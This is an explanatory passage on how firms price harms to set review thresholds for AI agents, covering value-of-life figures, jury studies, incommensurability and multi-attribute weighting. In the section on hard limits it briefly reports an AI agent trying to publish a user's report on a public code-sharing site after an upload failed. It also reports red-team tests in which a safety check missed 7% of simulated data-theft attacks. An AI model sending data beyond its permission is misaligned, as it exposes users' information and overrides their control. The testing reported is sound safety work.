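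The patient also did not consent to the risk, whereas the workers in wage studies at least took the job and the extra pay. According to the EPA, research generally finds that voluntariness, control and responsibility affect how people value safety, but there is no consensus on the direction or size of the effects. Viscusi argues that people may place a higher value on preventing deaths from product defects than on preventing deaths with a new safety feature, so the VSL may be a minimum for defects. An agent's wrong cancellation resembles a defect because it takes away something the patient was counting on. The firm can therefore defend $14.2 million more easily as a lower limit than as a best estimate.

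Knowing its patients' names does not rule out the firm's use of the VSL while nobody can tell which cancellation is wrong or which patient it will hurt. The VSL stops applying once the firm learns that a particular patient's oxygen will run out tonight, because the chance of death is no longer small. The firm should then send the oxygen without consulting a threshold, and an approval rule needs an exception for such cases. Some philosophers object to pricing even small risks of death, but this calculation does not address that objection.

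The EPA recommends one value for everyone, and found mixed evidence on whether people's willingness to pay falls with age or poor health. A manager might still propose a lower price for the firm's many old or ill patients because they have fewer healthy years left. The EPA tried a similar discount, for people over 65, in a 2003 analysis. The CPSC's notice quotes the economists Kniesner and Viscusi, who recall that the discount caused an outcry and that agencies have avoided such discounts since.

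### When the price becomes evidence

A firm that writes down a price for a patient's death may have to explain it to a jury. The best-known example involves the Ford Pinto, a small car. In 1972, a Pinto that had stopped on a freeway caught fire after another car hit it from behind. The driver died, and the passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was badly hurt. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. The court later reduced them to $3.5 million.

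The plaintiffs had used a Ford study that compared the cost of a safer fuel system, $11 a vehicle or $137.5 million in total, with $49.6 million of benefits. Viscusi points out that Ford prepared the study in response to a proposed safety regulation, and that it was about fires in rollovers, not rear collisions. The study valued each death by burning at $200,000, roughly what courts awarded the families of people who died. Such awards mainly replace lost income and do not measure what people would pay to avoid the danger, which is usually many times more.

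General Motors used the same $200,000 in a 1973 memo on fuel fires and concluded that preventing all of them was worth $2.20 per new car. In a later lawsuit, the plaintiffs said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. With a VSL of $7 million, Viscusi calculates a benefit of $77 per car. This overstates the benefit relative to the cost, because the $7 million is in 2000 dollars and prices had roughly quadrupled since the memo. In 1973 dollars the benefit is about $20, still more than twice the cost of moving the tank.

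An approval rule can go wrong in the same way. If the invented firm priced a patient's death at $800,000 because it expected a court to award that much, the 1 in 10,000 risk would cost $80 instead of $1,420. L would be $160, and the threshold would rise from 0.33% to 3.1%.

However, using a higher price may not protect a firm in court. Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* (2000) reported an experiment with 489 people eligible for jury service. Each group read a different version of a case in which a carmaker had decided against a safer electrical system. In the main versions, the change would have cost $40 million ($400 a vehicle) and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per death. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, then said whether they would award any and how much.

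| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the regulator's VSL | No lower | $10 million |

At the regulator's price, the company in the last row was right to reject the change, because it would have cost $4 million to prevent a $3 million loss. The company still received the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million served as an anchor, a starting number that jurors felt they had to exceed. In a follow-up where a staff engineer had done an analysis that the company never used, 89% of jurors favoured punitive damages, and the median award was $3 million.

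In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a comment on the experiment, MacCoun considers the result unsurprising after the Pinto controversy. The size of the effect in a real trial is harder to predict because the participants answered a survey about a short written case, while real jurors hear both sides and deliberate, and a judge can reduce their award. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* also found that a sample of state judges made fewer errors than the mock jurors when assessing damages. Viscusi's *Punitive Damages* (2002) found that awards depended on how the company presented its analysis.

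A firm might decide to write nothing down, as General Motors may have done before it recalled millions of cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014. Viscusi found no safety analysis of the switch in the company's 315-page investigation. He suspects, without proof, that earlier verdicts had discouraged such work. Thirteen deaths at the $9.1 million VSL then in use come to $118 million, more than the recall's estimated cost of $100 million. By January 2015, the administrator of the company's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims, which would raise the total to $455 million. An analysis that priced deaths soundly could have supported an earlier recall.

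The hypothetical firm faces the most legal risk when it lets a cancellation through without review and the patient dies. A jury would then compare the $5 cost of a review with the patient's death, just as the Pinto jury could compare $11 with a burned child. A written rule would be easier to defend if it used a current government VSL as a minimum and required human review of every cancellation for a patient who depends on the equipment. With 20 such patients a year, those reviews would cost $100, so the firm would gain little by skipping any.

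## Handling harms that resist a price

Some people think nobody should put a price on a small risk of death, and using a government's value for that risk does not answer their objection. People raise the same objection about privacy. An operator that agrees still has to decide which actions to review.

### Hard to measure, incommensurable or incomparable

"You can't put a price on that" may only mean that the harm is hard to measure. The invented medical equipment firm doesn't know how many customers would suffer fraud after a leak, but better records would help it find out. The phrase may also mean that the harm and money are incommensurable, so that no common unit of value measures both, however good the records are. The strongest claim is that the two are incomparable, so that nothing can be said about how they rank.

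These claims are easy to confuse because "incommensurable" has several meanings. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, writes that philosophers have used the word for a "jumble of loosely related ideas". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses it more strictly, for two things when neither is better and they are not equally good. Harms can be ranked even without a common unit. For example, a customer may be sure that leaking her medical history is worse than leaking her phone number, yet have no idea how many times worse.

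The small-improvement argument is the usual argument for incommensurability. The philosopher Joseph Raz applied it to a choice between careers in law and music, but it also works for privacy. Suppose one of the invented firm's customers compares two mistakes. In one, her employer learns that she uses a breathing device. In the other, a late delivery makes her miss her sister's wedding. She thinks neither is worse. The firm then offers her $20 in compensation for the leak. The leak with $20 is better than the leak without it, but she still doesn't think it is better than missing the wedding. If the two mistakes had been equally bad, the $20 would have made the leak the better option. So the two mistakes aren't equally bad, even though neither is worse.

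If the argument works, no common unit can measure both mistakes, because for any two numbers on one scale, either they are equal or one is larger. Some philosophers reply that the customer just lacks information, such as how her employer would react. Others, including John Broome, think "worse than" is vague in the way "bald" is, so it is indeterminate which mistake is worse.

Chang accepts the argument but denies that it shows incomparability. In her view such things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Adapting her reasoning, we can shrink the leak in small steps until the employer learns only the customer's phone number, which is clearly less bad than missing the wedding. If one such step can't make a comparable pair incomparable, which critics dispute, then the original leak is also comparable to missing the wedding.

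For approval rules, the argument matters mostly in close cases, because it requires two options so evenly matched that $20 doesn't settle the choice between them. A leaked file of 5,000 medical records is plainly worse than losing five minutes of people's time. The comparison becomes difficult when a leak is so unlikely that thousands of reviews would prevent only one leak.

In a close case, the firm can reasonably choose any rule that is no worse than the others, but it shouldn't keep switching. Suppose it can't rank a strict rule against a loose one. It could swap the strict rule for the loose one, then swap the loose one for a version of the strict rule with slightly slower reviewers. Each swap looks permissible, yet the firm ends up with a worse version of the rule it started with. Broome's answer is to keep the earlier choice unless one is ready to disown it.

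### Values that a price might damage

Raz also argued that refusing to compare can be part of what makes a relationship possible. People offered a large sum to leave a spouse for a month are usually indignant. Raz thinks that a person who would name a figure isn't capable of that kind of companionship. He doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more than money. Confidentiality may be similar, since a firm that would sell a customer's medical history for a high enough price isn't really keeping it in confidence. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

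Even if Raz is right, a firm that sets a review threshold is deciding how much effort to put into protection, not selling anything. Similarly, a person who would refuse any sum to leave a spouse may still skip a weekend visit home because the flight costs too much.

Elizabeth Anderson argues that if ranking two goods overall has no practical use, there is no truth about which is better. On her view, someone who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship should ask what she owes her mother and her friend, without totalling their values. The invented firm likewise owes its customers confidentiality and its patients safe deliveries. But Chang replies that people sometimes do have to compare such goods. A reviewer with time for only one more case has to make that kind of comparison.

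### The case against pricing

Kelman's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* attacked the practice on ethical grounds. According to the introduction to the replies by DeLong (*Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*) and others, he concluded that some actions are right even when their costs exceed their benefits, that nobody should support efforts to price things that aren't for sale, and that regulators already paid enough attention to costs.

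The objection is most persuasive when it concerns rights and consent. If customers have a right to confidentiality, they still have it when respecting it costs $5 and prevents an expected loss of only $4. Customers who gave the firm their medical details so that it could deliver equipment didn't agree to a higher risk of exposure so that it could save on reviewers.

Ackerman and Heinzerling (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, add the objection that a total doesn't show who gains and who loses. A $50,000 loss counts the same whether 5,000 customers lose $10 each or one patient loses everything they have. They also argue that the technical language of cost-benefit analysis keeps most people out of the debate.

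### Whether every threshold is a price

The standard reply is that every rule trades harms off, whether or not anyone states a price. If the firm reviews cancellations only when the chance of error exceeds 1%, it accepts some risk to patients to save time. With a $5 review and perfect reviewers, that rule has the lowest total cost if a wrong cancellation costs $500, and leaving that figure unstated doesn't make patients any safer.

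The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long defended cost-benefit analysis on similar practical grounds. Defenders of the method see the alternative as regulation by dogma, intuition or interest-group power, according to *Some Costs & Benefits of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. Shrader-Frechette (2025), in *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis*, argues that formal, economic and ethical objections do not undermine the method's value as a tool for environmentalists. Matthew Adler and Eric Posner defend it more modestly, as a way of estimating effects on overall well-being, which is only one of the things that matter morally.

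Leaving out the price doesn't avoid the trade-off, but a rule can imply a price of $500 without anyone having judged that $500 is right. The 1% might be a software default. If wages rose and a review cost $10, the same rule would imply $1,000, even though nobody cared more about patients.

The reply also doesn't show that only total loss counts. An operator can accept that it is making trade-offs and still protect some people more than minimizing total loss would justify. But this extra protection leaves less review time for others. The firm's reviewer could use an hour spent on files that are almost certainly correct to check 20 cancellations instead.

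### How people react when someone names a price

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied "taboo trade-offs", which set money against something people regard as sacred. In one experiment, 127 students from campus political groups judged five ordinary purchases, such as food and legal services, and nine contested ones, such as votes, body organs and adoption rights. Moral outrage averaged 2.68 on a seven-point scale for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the contested ones, though libertarians expressed little outrage at either.

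In another experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. Some read that the operation would cost $1 million that the hospital could spend on equipment and salaries. Others read that the only available liver could go to Johnny or to another sick child. The story also varied how long the director thought about it. Average outrage was as follows:

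| The director's choice | Decided quickly | Thought for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny instead of the $1 million | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Kept the $1 million for other needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Chose between two children | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Readers thought better of a director who agonised over choosing between two children, but worse of one who agonised over choosing between a child and money, even if he chose the child. An operator that carefully prices a patient's injury may therefore attract more blame than one that never considers it, much as the carmakers did from Viscusi's mock jurors. These reactions are a reason to explain a price carefully, but they don't show whether using one is wrong.

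*Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets* (Nielsen, 2021) tested whether personal data provokes the same response. The study recruited 346 American adults and analysed the 295 who passed comprehension checks. Participants read about John, who had a website whose data a broker wanted to buy, and either suggested a price or answered that the sale should not happen. The website served either college alumni or people trading car parts. Some participants saw no market price, some saw that such data sold for about one cent per user, and some could click to see the price.

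More than 40% of people refused to name a price. Lack of market knowledge wasn't the reason, because over 85% of those who could look up the price did so, and 40% of them still refused. Among those who named a price, the median was significantly above one cent in three of the four groups tested.

A follow-up compared data with an ordinary good. Nielsen (2024), in *Taboo and Technology*, asked 741 American adults what John should charge for either his users' data or unused paper:

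| Stated market price | Refused to price data | Refused to price paper |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 42.5% | 7.9% |
| $25 | 37.0% | 8.1% |

Neither the market price nor letting John share the proceeds with his users made a significant difference to refusals. But the only way to refuse was to say that the sale shouldn't go ahead, and someone who opposes selling data can still have a view on how much a firm should spend to protect it.

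People can also refuse to name a price because they are confused. In *What's bad is easy*, Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007) used 22 scenarios to separate choices that people find taboo from those that are merely difficult. An operator whose customers won't name a price should therefore ask them why.

People may find it easier to compare privacy with something other than money. Nielsen describes an experiment by Lee and Weber in which students decided whether fellow students would see their IQ or body fat percentage, and how many would see it. 63% of the students chose consistently when they traded one disclosure against another, but only 46% did when the trade involved money.

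### Hard limits

One way to respect a refusal to price a harm is to set a hard limit that no saving can override. Anthropic designed the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets outside the user's environment. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, and organisations can add their own limits. In one internal case, Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

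A hard limit applies only to what the check detects. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the check with artificial attacks that included data theft. The check missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic warns that the rate would differ in ordinary use.

Limits can also protect consent. In the framework of Tang and colleagues, an agent may consider only actions that it has verified permission to take and that stay within a bound on severe risk. It may not infer permission from a user's past behaviour. It then weighs the costs of the permitted actions. The invented firm could likewise forbid its agent to send a patient's records anywhere the patient hasn't authorised.

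That rule still leaves the chance that the address is wrong, and a ban on any risk would stop almost everything. Suppose the firm's agent sends 1,000 single records a year. Of these, 900 go to familiar clinics with a 0.05% chance of error, and 100 go to personal addresses with a 2% chance. The firm can block emails above a chosen probability of error:

| Highest chance of error allowed | Emails blocked | Records sent wrongly per year |
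|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 2.45 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.45 |
| Zero | 1,000 | 0 |

Going from no limit to a limit of 0.1% blocks about 50 emails for each misdirected record prevented, and going from 0.1% to zero blocks about 2,000. Even without setting a dollar price, a firm that settles on 0.1% has decided that preventing one misdirected record is worth blocking about 50 emails but not about 2,000.

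### The two-screen rule

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) combines an expected-loss rule with a cap on the probability of serious harm. It concerns agents that act on stored information, such as a customer's address from 60 days ago. That address might be good enough for mailing printed leaflets but need checking before the agent ships something valuable.

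An action may proceed only if it passes both screens:

expected loss ≤ δ, and probability that the loss exceeds δ ≤ ε.

Its expected loss must also be no greater than the cost of declining. Suppose the invented firm sets δ at $100 and ε at 1%, and declining an action costs $100:

| Action | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Chance of losing over $100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
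| Refund | 20% | $40 | $8 | 0% | Passes |
| Ship a machine to an old address | 2% | $3,000 | $60 | 2% | Fails the cap |
| Send the customer file | 0.5% | $50,000 | $250 | 0.5% | Fails on expected loss |

The cap suits harms that are hard to price, because the firm only has to decide which harms are serious. It could define "serious" as any injury to a patient and leave injuries out of the expected-loss screen.

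The cap has to be strict when the agent acts often. The paper's main tests used an ε of 5%, which could allow 100 serious harms over 2,000 cancellations a year. Limiting the expected number to one would require a cap of 0.05%, and the firm would need a lot of data to know whether it was meeting that cap.

In a simulated set of phone and messaging tasks, the rule let an approved action run in 44.17% of cases. None of those actions caused serious harm, and the agent carried out every original action that was safe. In a second environment, where Wang and colleagues tested only part of their method, the agent carried out 70.53% of the safe actions, and 7.89% of cases ended in harm. They report how many actions run because an agent could reach zero harm by declining everything. Their simulators don't score reputational damage or delayed effects.

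The paper also explains why some actions shouldn't go to a reviewer at all. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer judges right and wrong actions correctly 90% of the time. After the reviewer approves it, the chance of error is still

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.9), or about 0.11%.

If declining costs $100 and a review costs $5, declining without a review is cheapest once the loss exceeds about $84,000. An ordinary cost calculation can therefore justify a flat refusal when the harm is large enough, even if the firm doesn't know exactly how large it is.

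### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis reverses the threshold formula. The firm estimates the chance of error and the catch rate, then asks how large the loss would have to be for a review to pay for itself:

break-even loss = c / (p × d).

Suppose the chance of sending the file of 5,000 customer records to the wrong person is 1 in 1,000, and reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, the same share as Anthropic's paid testers. A $5 review then breaks even if the leak would cause a loss of 5 / (0.001 × 0.136), or about $36,800, which is $7.35 per customer. The firm only has to judge whether the leak would harm the average customer by at least that much, so it can decide without putting an exact price on privacy.

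It can subtract any loss it has already priced. If letters to customers would cost $20,000, the harm to privacy has to reach only about $16,800, or $3.35 each. The answer depends heavily on the two estimates:

| Chance of error | Break-even per customer, perfect reviewers | Break-even per customer, 13.6% caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $0.10 | $0.74 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.00 | $7.35 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10.00 | $73.53 |
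| 1 in 100,000 | $100.00 | $735.29 |

Hardly anyone would object to the review near the top of the table, but reasonable people would disagree about it near the bottom, and the method can't determine who is right.

Someone who rejects dollar values can do the same calculation in time. If the chance of error is 1 in 1,000 and reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, preventing one leak takes about 7,350 reviews. Each review takes three minutes of a reviewer's time and two minutes of a user's attention, so the total is about 368 hours of reviewing and 245 hours of waiting. The managers can ask whether they would spend that much time to keep 5,000 people's medical details private.

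### Reporting each harm separately

The firm can also compare whole rules without converting anything. These are yearly figures for its 200 file transfers and 2,000 cancellations, assuming perfect reviewers, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 for files and 1.1% for cancellations:

| What the firm reviews | Reviewer hours | Users' hours | Files sent wrongly | Wrong cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 22 |
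| Files only | 10 | 7 | 0 | 22 |
| Cancellations only | 100 | 67 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Both | 110 | 73 | 0 | 0 |

Preventing one leak takes about 83 person-hours of file review, and preventing one mistaken cancellation takes about eight person-hours of cancellation review. The firm could split the last column between patients who depend on their equipment and those who don't, which would partly address the objection about distribution.

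Keeping reviewer time in hours also avoids the imbalance in the EPA's turbine analysis, which gives industry's costs in dollars but only describes the health effects. A reader may then count those effects as zero.

The drawback of a table is that two managers could look at these figures and pick different rules, and neither would have to explain why. This is acceptable if the firm's managers meet once a year to settle a policy and record their reasons. But the firm's agent proposes actions all day, so the managers still have to turn their policy into a limit or threshold that it can apply.

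## Asking stakeholders how much each harm matters

The managers of the hypothetical medical equipment firm may not know what a customer's privacy is worth in dollars, but they may still be able to judge whether a leak is worse than a day without service. If they know what the day without service costs, they can use the comparison to price the leak. Multi-attribute utility analysis is a way to collect such comparisons from managers, customers or anyone else with a stake in the agent's mistakes, and turn them into numbers. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard version in a 1976 book.

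### Scoring, weighting and adding

An analyst starts by listing the harms and choosing a measurable scale for each. For this firm, the harms might be records exposed (up to 5,000), hours of service lost (up to 20) and customers misled (up to 200). On each scale, no harm scores 0, the worst level scores 1, and other levels fall in between. Total harm is then

H = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃,

where each s is a score, each w is a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Textbooks usually give the best level a 1, but scoring the worst level as 1 makes a higher total mean more harm.

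Adding up the harms is legitimate only if the trade-off a person makes between some of them doesn't depend on the levels of the others. Smith and Dyer (2021) call this condition mutual preferential independence in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*. Suppose a manager thinks that exposing 200 records is as bad as two hours without service. If the agent has also told those 200 customers that their data is safe, they won't change their passwords, and the manager may think the leak is as bad as six hours without service. The trade-off between records and hours then depends on how many customers were misled, so no fixed weights can represent this manager's view. The firm could fix this by counting leaks that customers know about separately from leaks they don't know about.

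Smith and Dyer show that adding scores for separate attributes can go wrong even when the trade-offs between them are stable. In their example, a person judges a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length and a term for consumption. An additive formula can reproduce that ranking only by adding the logarithms of the three terms. The person would naturally put the midpoint between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1 at 0.6, but the additive formula requires 0.447. Scores built on 0.6 can rank lives in the wrong order. The harm from an outage is a similar product, roughly hours multiplied by customers affected, so a firm whose outages affect different numbers of customers should score customer-hours on one scale instead of scoring hours and customers separately.

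Approval rules also average over uncertain outcomes, which requires a further condition. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) gives a theorem for three or more attributes. If the trade-offs between one attribute and each of the others are stable, and attitudes to gambles on that attribute don't depend on the rest, then the formula must be either a sum or a particular kind of product. It is a sum only if the constants for the separate attributes add up to 1.

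The firm can use gambles to test whether the harms can be added. Suppose a manager thinks the worst leak alone is as bad as a 50% chance of all three harms at their worst. If the matching chances are 30% for the misled customers and 20% for the outage, the three chances total 100% and the harms can be added. If the total were 70%, the manager would consider the three harms together worse than the sum of the three taken separately.

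### Swing weighting

Weights usually come from a procedure called swing weighting, which asks how much it matters to move each harm from its worst level to its best. The British government's guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, updated in 2024, describes a simple version. The firm could use it as follows, with invented answers:

1. Describe a mistake with every harm at its worst: 5,000 records exposed, 20 hours of service lost and 200 customers misled.
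2. Ask which harm the person would remove if they could remove only one. The person chooses the leak, which gets 100 points.
3. Ask how much removing each of the others would be worth by comparison. The person gives 60 points to the misled customers and 40 to the outage.
4. Divide by the total of 200 points, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.
5. Check the answers with a new question. These weights imply that removing the leak is exactly as good as removing both of the other harms. If the person disagrees, they should change the points.

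To convert the weights to dollars, the firm needs one harm with a known price. Suppose each hour of lost service makes 50 customers lose an hour each. At the American health department's value of about $20 for an hour of unpaid time, that is $1,000 an hour, or $20,000 for 20 hours. Since $20,000 corresponds to 40 points, each point is worth $500:

| Harm | Worst level | Points | Weight | Loss at worst level | Price per unit |
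|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records exposed | 5,000 | 100 | 0.5 | $50,000 | $10 |
| Customers misled | 200 | 60 | 0.3 | $30,000 | $150 |
| Hours of service lost | 20 | 40 | 0.2 | $20,000 | $1,000 |

A mistake that exposes 1,000 records, misleads 50 customers and stops service for five hours scores 0.2, 0.25 and 0.25 on the three harms. The weighted total is 0.225 of the $100,000 worst case, or $22,500. If a review costs $5 and always catches the mistake, it is worthwhile when the chance of the mistake is above about 1 in 4,500. These figures assume that every exposed record does equal harm. The British guide's simple version makes the same kind of assumption about quantities.

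Any error in the points for the outage affects all the other prices. If the person had given it 20 points instead of 40, each point would be worth $1,000, and the prices of a record and a misled customer would double. The firm should therefore use a harm that gets a lot of points to convert points to dollars, and check the result against a second harm whose price it knows.

### Weights without ranges

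People often rate the importance of "privacy" or "service" without knowing how much of either is at stake, and such ratings can't be converted to dollars. A customer who considers privacy more important than service still wouldn't want the firm to shut down for a month to protect one phone number. In the British guide's example, a family choosing a car cares a great deal about safety, but safety should have little weight if every car on their list is about equally safe.

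*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives the example of a car buyer who sets a weight for price without considering how little the prices differ. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the buyer gives price a weight of 0.7. If the cheapest car gets 10 for price and the most expensive gets 0, the cheapest scores 7.0 overall and the most expensive 3.0, even though the latter costs only $200 more and is clearly better in every other respect. Adjusting the weights for the ranges cuts the weight on price to about 0.18, and the most expensive car then wins 8.2 to 1.8.

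Experiments show that people make only part of this adjustment. Researchers measure it with an index that is 1 when weights change fully with the range and 0 when they don't change at all. For the three methods Fischer compared in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), Monat reports an index of 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 for swing weights, and 0.63 to 0.78 when people stated how much of one attribute they would give up for another. Two methods tested in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* averaged only 0.34. In an earlier experiment by Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, the ranges had almost no effect on students' ratings of what mattered in choosing apartments and sites for gas plants.

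Swing weighting is therefore better than asking about importance, but it doesn't solve the problem. At an index of 0.62, the price weight in Monat's example would be 0.51, and the cheapest car would still win, by 5.1 to 4.9. Fischer's trade-off questions accounted for ranges better but gave more weight to the most important attribute than the other methods did.

Monat recommends that people keep their importance ratings and score each option on a fixed "global" scale, from the worst level they can imagine to the best. This prevents small differences from looking large, but two people may imagine very different worst cases. If one customer's worst case is a leak of 100 records and another's is a leak of 5 million, equal ratings imply very different prices per record.

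The firm can test for range errors by telling half its respondents that the worst leak is 5,000 records and the other half that it is 10,000. If each record does the same harm, the second group should give the leak twice as many points relative to the other harms. If both groups give it the same points, the estimated price falls from $10 per record in the first group to $5 in the second, because the same points cover twice as many records.

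### Splitting, double counting and anchoring

People also tend to give a harm more weight when an analyst lists it in more detail. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weigh three objectives, described by three to six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The bias appeared with several methods, though it was somewhat smaller when people judged whole options instead of separate attributes.

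*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* suggests that people start by giving every item equal weight and then adjust too little. Suppose respondents' real weights are 0.5 for the leak, 0.3 for misled customers and 0.2 for the outage, but their answers move only halfway from equal weights towards these. With three items on the list, the leak gets 0.42 and the outage 0.27, which makes a record worth $6.25. If the firm splits the leak into medical details, addresses and payment data, and respondents' real weights stay the same, the three parts together get 0.55 and the outage gets 0.20, which makes a record worth $11.

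Double counting is a different error, in which the list contains the same harm twice. If the firm lists both "records exposed" and "customers who suffer fraud", people may already have thought about fraud when they weighed the records. The British guide advises against criteria that cause one another. It recommends investigating when the scores for two criteria rise and fall together, or when respondents answer that "it depends" on another criterion. Correlation alone doesn't prove double counting, since an agent's largest mistakes may both expose records and mislead customers.

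People may also anchor on the first number they hear. A facilitator who asks "Is the outage about half as bad?" will probably get many answers near 50. The firm can look for answers that cluster around the suggested number, or give different people different starting points, as in the survey of Facebook users whose privacy valuations fell when they saw a lower price range. In a group, the first person to speak can have the same effect, so people should write down their points before they discuss them.

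*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) identifies 12 mistakes that keep people from stating useful trade-offs. A trade-off is how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. The firm can avoid many errors by always asking about two specific changes, such as 5,000 records and 20 hours, instead of two topics.

### Rankings and paired choices

Ranking harms is much quicker than giving them points. *AI Harmonics* (2025) recommends using only how people rank AI harms, because they may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss but disagree about how much worse. One common formula turns a ranking into weights by averaging all the sets of weights that fit it. For three harms, the weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11.

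If the firm applied these weights to its own ranking, with the leak first and the outage last, a leaked record would cost $22 and a misled customer $250, compared with $10 and $150 under swing weighting. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from the formula. Rankings may be good enough for choosing which harms to study first, but they are a poor basis for setting a review threshold.

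In pairwise methods, stakeholders say how many times worse one harm is than another. The best known, the Analytic Hierarchy Process, combines the answers into a set of weights. It also exposes contradictions. For example, someone who thinks the leak is twice as bad as misleading customers, and misleading customers is twice as bad as the outage, should rate the leak four times as bad as the outage. But ten harms would require 45 comparisons, and the questions still need ranges. Different methods can also produce different rankings from the same information, as Kujawski shows in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* using the 2002 Olympic figure skating competition.

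The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much healthy life people lose to each disease, uses a simpler paired question. Respondents read short descriptions of two people and choose the healthier one. The more respondents agree, the further apart the model places the two conditions in severity. Researchers use further questions about the value of health programmes to fix the ends of the scale.

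This approach depends on people disagreeing. If every customer thinks a leak of 5,000 records is worse than a 20-hour outage, the firm doesn't learn how much worse. It could vary the size of the leak until customers disagree. If half think a leak of 2,000 records is worse than the outage and half think the outage is worse, the typical customer considers the two equally bad. The outage costs $20,000, so each leaked record costs $10. Each respondent answers only a few easy questions, but the firm needs many respondents.

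### Surveys of security specialists, AI experts and the public

Butler's *Security attribute evaluation method* (about 2002) describes a computer security method close to what an agent's operator needs. Butler started from a multi-attribute assessment of the risks to a financial and accounting system. Security specialists then estimated how much each countermeasure would reduce those risks, and Butler compared alternative designs with the organisation's existing one. Human review is also a countermeasure, so an operator could list it alongside access controls or automated checks.

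Recent AI surveys are less useful for setting prices. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, letting them revise their ratings after seeing other people's reasons. "Catastrophic" on their five-point scale meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. Treating these thresholds as equivalent would value one death at $100,000, about 1/140 of the value of a statistical life used by the US Department of Transportation. Saeri and colleagues warn that the levels for different harms may not be equivalent. An operator can use the ratings to see which risks worry experts, but not to convert deaths into dollars.

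The experts' answers also depended on which question they were asked. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth when all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, but only twentieth when experts rated the severity of risks in their own fields. Even the most common concern, weapons and cyberattacks, was in the top three for only 27% of the experts.

*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) surveyed 1,789 American adults online, asking them to choose between five values for AI systems, such as safety and honesty, two at a time. They saw each pair twice, with the order reversed. The 1,649 people whose answers the researchers kept made the same choice both times for about 79% of pairs. They took about nine seconds longer over pairs where they switched, which suggests that they found the two options nearly equal. An operator could repeat its own questions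 this way to avoid mistaking hesitation for a firm opinion. But counting how often people choose safety over honesty doesn't show how much of one they would give up for the other.

Answers about one use of AI may not apply to another. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) asked people to trade fairness against several privacy risks in automated decisions about insurance, jobs, mortgages and prison. The setting made no significant difference for most of the trade-offs. But when the risk was that someone could infer general facts about the people in the system's data, preferences for insurance and mortgage decisions differed significantly from those for job and prison decisions. The medical equipment firm should therefore ask about its own agent's mistakes instead of borrowing weights from a survey about loans.

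### Whose weights to use

The people who set the weights are often not the people at risk. The ratings in the survey by Saeri and colleagues came from experts, who judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks. The firm could ask its security staff, who know how leaks happen but not what it is like to wait for a breathing device. It should also ask the patients, through a carer if they are too ill to fill in a form. People who aren't customers may also be at risk, and some groups may want to add harms to the list. Keller (2015) describes building a separate list of objectives for each group when their views differ greatly, such as those of a German industry association and the German Catholic Church.

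Averaging everyone's weights would give the firm a single price, but it can hide disagreement where the stakes are highest. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated AI responses to people with mental health problems. They disagreed most on suicide and self-harm, where their scores were an average of 0.60 and 0.57 points from the mean, compared with 0.46 for attention deficit disorder. Likely reasons include different tolerance for risk and different views on how directive a response should be. An average of such ratings may describe an approach that none of them would recommend.

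Voting on the harms can fail altogether. Suppose three equally large groups rank them from worst to least bad:

| Group | Worst | Second | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leak | Misled customers | Outage |
| B | Misled customers | Outage | Leak |
| C | Outage | Leak | Misled customers |

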